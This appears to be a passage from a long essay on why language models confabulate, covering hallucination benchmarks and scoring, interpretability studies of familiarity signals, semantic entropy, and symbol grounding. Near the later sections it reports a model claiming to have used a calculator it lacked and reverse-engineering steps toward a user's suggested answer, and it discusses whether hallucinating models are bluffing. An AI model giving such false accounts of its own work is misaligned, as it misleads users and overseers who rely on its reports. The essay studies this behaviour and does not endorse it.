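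A more recent source is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, and models must answer from memory. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

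When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new set with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page for October 2026. Most models score lower on the new set because it is harder, so the 54 isn't directly comparable with the 44.

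The page also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest accuracy on the page. Since its main score was 46, it must have got about 22% wrong, which leaves 10% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22/32, or about 69%, although fewer than a quarter of its answers were wrong.

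*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, misdefines this rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It then reports a model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which on that definition would make the right and wrong answers add up to 142%. The model actually got 88% of the remaining 46% wrong, or about 40% of all the questions. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly points out that Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 91% doesn't mean that 91% of its answers are false.

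A low rate can also mislead, because a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The lowest in September's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, which means only that the model seldom gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results are more impressive. Its main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Whether it beats Claude Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46, and with a penalty of 3 it would lead by about 45 to 2. So a model can now answer most hard questions correctly from memory without giving wrong answers to most of the rest.

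Leaderboards have also begun to give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. This goes beyond removing the reward for guessing. With Claude Fable 5.1's rounded figures, the two parts add about 8.36 points to its index. If the model abstained less and answered one more question in every hundred, wrong answers would lower that contribution to about 8.21. Even correct answers would lower it to 8.35, because each one raises the hallucination rate by shrinking its denominator.

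### Where the guessing starts and why it persists

The most serious objection to the incentive argument is that base models confabulate before anyone has graded them. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In their account, pretraining on incomplete data produces the errors, and grading explains why later training fails to remove them.

Confabulation might persist even without a reward for guessing. If developers fine-tune a model on confident answers from well-informed people, as in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, it will go on guessing because nobody has taught it to stop. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and algorithms. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from the pressure to score well. Developers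 can resist that pressure, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without penalties for errors.

There is much better evidence that a model's willingness to guess can vary separately from its knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of subjects satisfactorily. Llama described 30% of subjects falsely and Gemma 59%, because Llama abstained far more often. The drawback of caution is that more questions go unanswered. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions on that test.

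GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are an even clearer example. Adding an instruction about scoring raised its share of wrong answers from 21% to 77% without changing anything the model had learned. Its training text may explain why it didn't know those answers, but it can't explain why the share of wrong answers rose.

Incentives don't easily explain one other finding from the *Nature* experiment. When Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, the four leading models generally abstained more, but without the safeguard they all still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. The announced scoring no longer rewarded guesses, so the scoring can't explain them. Either earlier training had made the habit of guessing too strong for an instruction to override, or the models greatly overestimated their chances of being right.

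## The view that models misjudge what they know

A model that overestimates its chances of being right may still contain some information about which questions it can answer. According to the misjudged-knowledge view, it confabulates when that information is wrong or has too little effect on the reply.

### Predicting which answers will be right

Early evidence for such a signal came from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, a model answered a question, then had to mark its own answer true or false. The researchers used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its confidence. The largest model's answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated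 and mostly near 50%.

In another test, the model had to predict whether it could answer a question before seeing any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model to predict what share of them would be right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen question it can answer than to a randomly chosen one it can't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On new trivia questions, the largest model scored 0.864. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on completing stories. Its predictions on other kinds of task were also badly calibrated, and usually too low.

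The predictions responded sensibly to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the prediction to 78%, although the training had used only questions without added text.

A model could predict its own results well by learning which questions are hard in general, without learning anything about itself. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the predictions were based partly on information specific to the individual model.

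They also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its confidence seemed badly miscalibrated, but flattening all its probabilities by the same fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. Post-training had distorted this model's probabilities, but they still contained information about which answers were likely to be correct.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

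Later research looked for the signal inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the output changes.

In 2025, interpretability researchers used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. Refusal was the default because a group of features, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", became active whenever a user addressed the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group's activity. A question about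 Michael Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

Turning up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, which did not fit the explanation. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their usual levels to get interesting effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

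The same circuit may explain how the model comes to confabulate. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

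This could explain the invented dissertation titles. Adam Kalai has published a lot, so his name probably appears many times in models' training data, but the models may never have learned the title of his thesis. Nobody has traced how models produced those particular replies. If the mechanism is common, though, models should confabulate most about moderately well-known people, because they decline questions about unknown people and can answer questions about very famous ones.

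Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they searched for features that separated the two groups. One was active on "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

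They tested these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unfamiliar-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Turning up the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models. The unfamiliar-name feature also interfered with recall by reducing attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it.

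The researchers found these features in the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining on text had therefore already produced a signal of unfamiliarity, and fine-tuning had apparently connected it to refusal. This is evidence against the view that a model trained on text cannot represent its own ignorance.

But a model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted wrong answers in cases where a chat model did answer. The best feature in an older, smaller Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable. In ordinary text, this feature was active where writers reported missing information, such as in a news story that said the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model may have learned to represent missing information partly from people who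 wrote about it.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons, the basic computing units of a network, in six models. They sampled several answers to each trivia question and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words that contained the answer. They then fitted a classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible. It selected between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000, which they named H-neurons.

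The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifier sorted correctly in four of the models. For comparison, the researchers fitted another classifier to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The invented subjects included a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented subjects, H-neurons | Invented subjects, random neurons |
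|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |

The classifiers' success on invented subjects is impressive because they had learned only from trivia. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, in which the H-neurons did worse than random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as the idea that cats have feathers), follow misleading documents, accept a user's mistaken objections and help with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the neurons underlie a tendency to comply with the user, and that confabulation is one result of this tendency.

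That conclusion is closer to the rewarded-guessing view than to the view that models misjudge what they know, because a model that answers too readily might guess even when its signal of ignorance is accurate. But the same neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, before post-training rewarded them for pleasing users. Post-training could still have strengthened the tendency.

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. The classifiers again predicted false answers. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on general questions from the web.

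The evidence that these neurons control anything was much weaker. Switching off nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling their activity had little effect. Cavus and colleagues say the fall confirms a causal effect because it was statistically significant, but a fall in accuracy is strange if the neurons cause confabulation. One possible explanation is that their scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer. If switching off the neurons made the model more cautious, it might have declined some questions that it would otherwise have got right. The accuracy figure can't distinguish an increase in refusals from an increase in false answers.

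The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary, because the signal they carried, though real, was not specific to them. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had activity closely correlated with that of neurons left out. A slightly different sample of questions, or another fitting method, often produced a different list.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

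A model's uncertainty also shows in its outputs, because its answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. But correct answers can also vary in wording, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in 2024 by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. It uses a language model to judge whether two answers imply each other, and groups them together if they do.

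Suppose someone asks five times where a certain chemist took her doctorate, and the replies are "MIT", "She took it at MIT", "Harvard", "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and "Stanford". The five strings form three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In its simplest version, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c) = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give about 1.61. If we counted every wording as a separate answer, this example would also score 1.61, as though the model had never repeated itself. A program can decline to answer whenever the score passes some threshold.

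Farquhar and colleagues tested this with ten answers per question, on 30 combinations of models and tasks. The average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy measured on the wording, 0.698 for the true-or-false test from Kadavath and colleagues, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The classifier did worse when the new questions were unlike those it was trained on.

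Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. A model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". The program treated these as conflicting answers and flagged a confabulation, though the date was right.

The answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA is a simple version of the same idea. Its success is good evidence that the models they tested had a usable signal of when they didn't know an answer, but answered anyway.

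These methods can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a later paper on the same problem, takes incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief, but a stable answer can still be false. For example, if the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained gave the same confident wrong answer about a stranger each time, its semantic entropy would be zero.

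### Having the facts and choosing wrongly

A model can also fail to use a fact it has. The July 2026 paper *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biographical description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. The model had to pick the right person without searching the web. The researchers also asked it two separate questions to check whether it had the deciding facts about each candidate.

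| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Questions with both facts known | Wrong choices when both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | none | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | yes | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
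| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

With little thinking, Claude made 61% of its wrong choices on questions for which it had given both facts correctly. Some of those correct replies may have been lucky guesses, which would exaggerate how much it knew. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight settings made no errors at all. (Gemini's low error rate needs some caution, because a Gemini model helped to write the questions.)

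The researchers blame strong associations from training. In one of their examples, a description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein, because training text links him so strongly with relativity. In their mathematical account, where $\pi$ is the frequency of an association in the training text, the odds of the wrong answer satisfy

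$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}}$$

The proof assumes that the wording of the question doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Nobody outside the companies can count these associations in the training text, so the experiment tests only the resulting behaviour.

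A simple preference for famous names can't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the pair in 61% of the questions, but models erred less often on those. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, chose wrongly in 8.2% of them and in 13.5% of the others. Perhaps models have learned more about famous people, including facts that rule them out.

In a second set of 500 questions, the prompt included the information that decides the answer. One example in the paper is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the full set, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.

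Neither set offered "I don't know" as an option, and a wrong choice between two given answers is closer to a reasoning mistake than to an invented birthday. The researchers say their experiments don't cover invention caused by missing knowledge. The results do show that having the relevant facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Such errors are also hard to detect. When a small Llama model answered the scientist questions, semantic entropy detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.528, barely better than chance, because the model was often confidently wrong. Three detectors that used its activations scored between 0.569 and 0.657. A program that compared each answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987, but a system with those profiles could have given them to the model before it answered.

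*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. It disputes that internal signals reliably distinguish the first kind from correct answers, since the same training produced both. If this is right, a signal of ignorance should work fairly well for a made-up medicine and poorly for a false but natural association, such as crediting Karpathy with a famous paper in his own field.

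### Whether a confabulating model is bluffing

Scott Alexander goes further in his Astral Codex Ten post on guessing. He writes that when researchers observe a model while it hallucinates, features related to deception are active, so it fails a kind of lie detector test. He first called the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. He accepts that the model is giving its best guess, but he thinks it knows how unlikely the guess is to be right.

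Alexander doesn't name the model or give the number of cases, so his claim is weak evidence on its own. Even a well-documented result would not prove that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, and one that appears in stories about liars might also respond to fiction or to any invented detail. A better test would be to turn the feature down and see whether the model then admits that it doesn't know. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 met that standard, but they concerned familiarity rather than deception.

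The term "lie detector" is also misleading. One of the detectors tried on the scientist questions, from Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, learns from statements labelled true or false, so it can at best detect falsehood rather than lying. Its AUROC on those questions was 0.657.

Asking a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it knows it is bluffing, because models' descriptions of their own workings are often confabulations themselves. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. They traced the calculation and found two parallel processes, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. People describe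 that method when they explain a sum in writing, and no text that the model learned from could have described its own two processes.

The model did worse on a harder problem, the cosine of 23,423. It couldn't compute this directly and had no calculator, but it wrote that it had used one. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to produce steps that led there.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a simpler kind of self-report by asking Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Turning up the familiar-name feature pushed it only slightly further towards "yes". By contrast, the matching feature for unfamiliar names almost completely controlled whether the model declined a question. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on a signal that has little influence on its self-reports.

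A model does not necessarily use every signal that researchers can read from it. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers three possible reasons for this, including that training on human preferences may favour any answer over none and that typical training data contain few examples of people saying "I don't know".

### How this fits with the case against text

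The misjudged-knowledge view needs something like those two reasons, which come from the rewarded-guessing and hidden-context views, because an internal signal of ignorance doesn't by itself make a model decline to answer. Pretraining does little to connect the signal to declining, since the gaps in the writers' knowledge don't match the gaps in the model's. Text-only training can explain why the connection is missing at first, and the familiar-name mechanism can explain which questions the model still answers without knowing the answer after developers have added the connection.

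Training on text also affects the kind of signal a model has about what it knows. Pretraining adjusts the same parameters for every document and keeps no record of which document each fact came from. People can sometimes remember where they learned a fact, but a model can learn that a claim appears in Wikipedia, for example, only if some text mentions this. The remaining signal is mostly familiarity, and a famous author's name next to a famous title in the same field is familiar whether or not that author wrote the work.

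The two explanations imply different remedies. If a model lacked any sign of its own ignorance because it had learned only from text, it would need a different kind of data. But the signals in Gemma 2 and Llama arose from training on text, and developers can use more text to connect them to refusals. To do so, developers need to find out which questions the model gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues did this by grading 30 of a model's answers to each trivia question. This is a form of feedback, but it requires only an answer key and no contact with the world.

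Adding images to the training data might not prevent the misfire either. A model trained on thousands of photographs of an actor would recognize his face, and that could suppress a refusal just as recognizing his name does, even if none of the photographs showed when he was born.

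## How much about the world can be learned from text alone

A model trained only on text can recognize an actor's name but has never been shown the actor's face. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model can mean anything by the name, and some blame confabulation on the lack of a link between words and things. If that is the main cause, models trained on text should learn least, and confabulate most, about whatever people learn through their senses. Researchers have often tested whether models learn least about these things, but seldom whether they confabulate most about them.

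### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting some basic words to the world through the senses and building the rest from them. A child who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse", and will then recognize a zebra at first sight. *Language writ large*, a more recent article on the problem, argues that language models completely lack this sensory connection. It suggests that they still do so well partly because human language, in very large amounts, has constraints of its own.

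The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, though it has never seen the islands. Eventually it starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It can manage small talk, and when the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

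Bender and Koller concluded that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They were not trying to explain false statements, but the octopus in their thought experiment is in much the same position as a model that invents a birthday, because it has to send some reply and knows only what replies usually look like. The comparison is weaker for the bear attack. The octopus had seen only two people's chat, whereas a language model's training text includes accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears. An octopus that had read such text could have sent good advice, whether or not it understood any of it.

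Language models are built on the idea that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it, without considering what the word refers to. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, treats false output as a direct consequence of this design and says that even true output is true only by accident. "Accident" seems the wrong word for a model that names nearly every country's capital correctly by repeating what informed people wrote.

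### A formal version of the argument

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. They compare two ways a person can get from a question to a claim about the world, by consulting reliable material and interpreting it or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. A third arrow represents direct experience of the world, which people have and models lack. They conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because the models use text whose words people have already connected to things.

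Let $h$ be a person's situation, meaning what they know and what they want to find out. Let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable material in that situation, and let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set of claims that the user reads in the model's output. The model avoids hallucination in that situation if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

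so every claim it makes must have support. A lucky guess fails this test, as it would under the definition of confabulation used here. Floridi and colleagues argue that failures are inevitable because a model without grounding can't tell a statistically plausible sentence from a true one. It might put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, since both city names are only tokens to it.

The mathematics doesn't establish this. The test compares two sets of claims, both from recorded material, and doesn't use the arrow for experience, as they acknowledge. Two programs with no grounding could pass it. One always replies "I don't know". If we read that reply as making no claim, the program passes in every situation, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The other is the small program that Kalai and colleagues described, with its database and calculator, which would pass if its database were reliable.

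The framework is more useful for ambiguous questions. People in different situations can type the same words, and the model receives only the words. A reply is safe for all of them only if its claims have support in every one of those situations:

$$P_{\text{AI}} \subseteq \bigcap_{h \,:\, p(h) = q} P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

This restates the hidden-context argument in another notation, where $p(h)$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h$ types and $q$ is the prompt the model received. Suppose three office workers with meetings at 10, 2 and 4 all ask when their meeting is. No time is correct for all three, so a safe reply can't name one.

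Floridi and colleagues don't think pictures would supply grounding either, since a photograph is also a representation made by people. So on their view, the problem is learning from any kind of record, including text.

### Meaning from other words

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who work on human cognition and on AI, argued that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, and that text is full of information about those relations. For example, someone can learn what an aunt is from how the word relates to "sister", "parent" and "niece", without ever meeting an aunt. Floridi and colleagues reply that in people these relations rest on sensory experience and social practice, so a model that copies the pattern captures little of the meaning.

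In a 2025 paper, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. They consider one kind central, in which an internal state of the model refers to a particular thing in the world. They think training on human feedback might achieve this, because it gives the model's internal states a function that depends on how things are in the world. They also think pretraining alone might be enough in narrow areas where researchers have found internal states that track the world. Floridi and colleagues call any such connection parasitic, because the model detects patterns in what people wrote and has no causal link of its own to the things they wrote about.

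People also borrow reference in this way. Hardly anyone who talks about Neil Armstrong met him, and Floridi and colleagues list reading as one way a person learns that Paris is the capital of France. They could reply that readers have at least seen other cities. That experience may well affect how deeply readers understand the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", but it doesn't make the sentence more likely to be true.

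*Symbols and grounding in large language models* accepts that informed people disagree about the role of grounding in human meaning, and proposes the more practical approach of looking for measurable differences between text-only systems and grounded ones. If there are none on a given task, there is little reason to think grounding matters for it. Colour is a natural place to look, because text conveys it only indirectly.

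### The colour of a banana

In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention a colour that readers will assume. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether this reporting bias misleads language models. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the answers, the book counts and the predictions of 14 text-only models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the best models of three families scored about 63 against the book counts but only 40 to 43 against people's judgements.

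The bias was strongest for objects with one typical colour, as expected from theory. A colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of these objects, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Paik and colleagues also trained small networks to read colours from the models' internal representations. They got a score of 63.9 with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and 54.9 with the better of two text-only models. They concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can learn.

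A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on much larger models, still trained only on text, and got a very different result. The table shows how often each model picked the most typical colour of the 198 single-colour objects. The GPT-3 and PaLM models had five worked examples in the prompt, and the GPT-3 sizes are third-party estimates.

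| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google's books | none | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew, its answers on the full set of objects moved towards human judgements and slightly away from the word counts. Liu and colleagues discuss ten errors by the largest version and consider only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake. They allow that the larger models may just be better at using longer passages, where a writer eventually mentions the colour, but in that case the models would still be learning the colour from text.

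The largest PaLM model got 53.0% of the single-colour objects right without worked examples and 80.8% with five. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of 198 objects, so it must have already learned many of those colours without being able to use them reliably. A test without examples would have understated how much it had learned from text.

### What people born blind know about colour

Experiments suggest that people born blind can learn more about colour than the philosopher John Locke thought. He believed such a person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but might suppose that the word described their texture. When Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021) asked blind people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, their answers resembled those of sighted people. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim,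 Aheimer and colleagues (2021) studied people's understanding of why things have the colours they do. According to the National Eye Institute's summary (2021), people born blind understand as well as sighted people do that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why.

Particular colours are harder to learn from words alone. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' sorting was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean they had sorted the animals identically.

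If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best, since sighted people found it by far the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This method fails for colour, since polar bears, sheep and swans are all white, and elephants and pigeons are both grey.

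An animal's colour is close to what Kalai and colleagues call an arbitrary fact, because little else predicts it. This explains the blind participants' weaker results on colour at least as well as their lack of sight does, since most people also learn the shape of a rhinoceros by sight, yet the blind participants did well on shape. But the two explanations are hard to separate here, because colour is also the only one of the three properties that nobody can learn by touch.

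People can also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

Blind people still touch and hear things, move around in the world and talk with people who correct them, so they are not a model of text-only learning. The experiments show that language can replace much of what sight provides for someone who has the other senses, but not that it can replace all the senses at once.

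### Smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. Seven scales covered qualities such as emotional tone and how easy a thing is to imagine. Six covered the senses (for example, how much do you experience "flower" by smelling?), and five covered movements of different parts of the body.

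The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. This was true in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six matches on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, and none from the two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movement less often than other things, or that understanding it may depend more on having a body.

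GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. The equivalent figure for Google's Gemini over PaLM was 26%. These results don't establish that training on text alone held the older models back, because the newer models differed from them in much more than their training images. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with people about taste less than they agreed with each other, by 2.79 standard deviations, and for GPT-4 the gap was 0.05. Something other than images must have closed that gap, since photographs don't contain tastes.

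Other work also suggests that models learn more about the senses from language than their first answers show. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by fine-tuning the models on some of the human ratings. Qiu (2025) found that conceptual structures learned purely from predicting language matched human judgements and aligned closely with patterns of brain activity.

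Language models resemble people less when asked open questions about a word than when asked about specific properties. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 recent models abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked what came to mind. People tend to mention feelings and experiences, while the models mentioned fewer feelings and more words merely associated with the noun. Across the kinds of property listed for each word, the best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 expected between two groups of people. When the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch, sound and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on the direct questions but not reliably better on the open ones.

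So most of the information was there, and the models did not draw on it as people do, much like the blind participants who could name a tomato's colour but didn't sort by it. Lack of images is a poor explanation for the difference, because the models included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from a family trained on pictures and video. (The people in the first experiment had also responded to German words, and the models to the original study's English translations, but a second experiment, based on a different study, gave a similar gap.)

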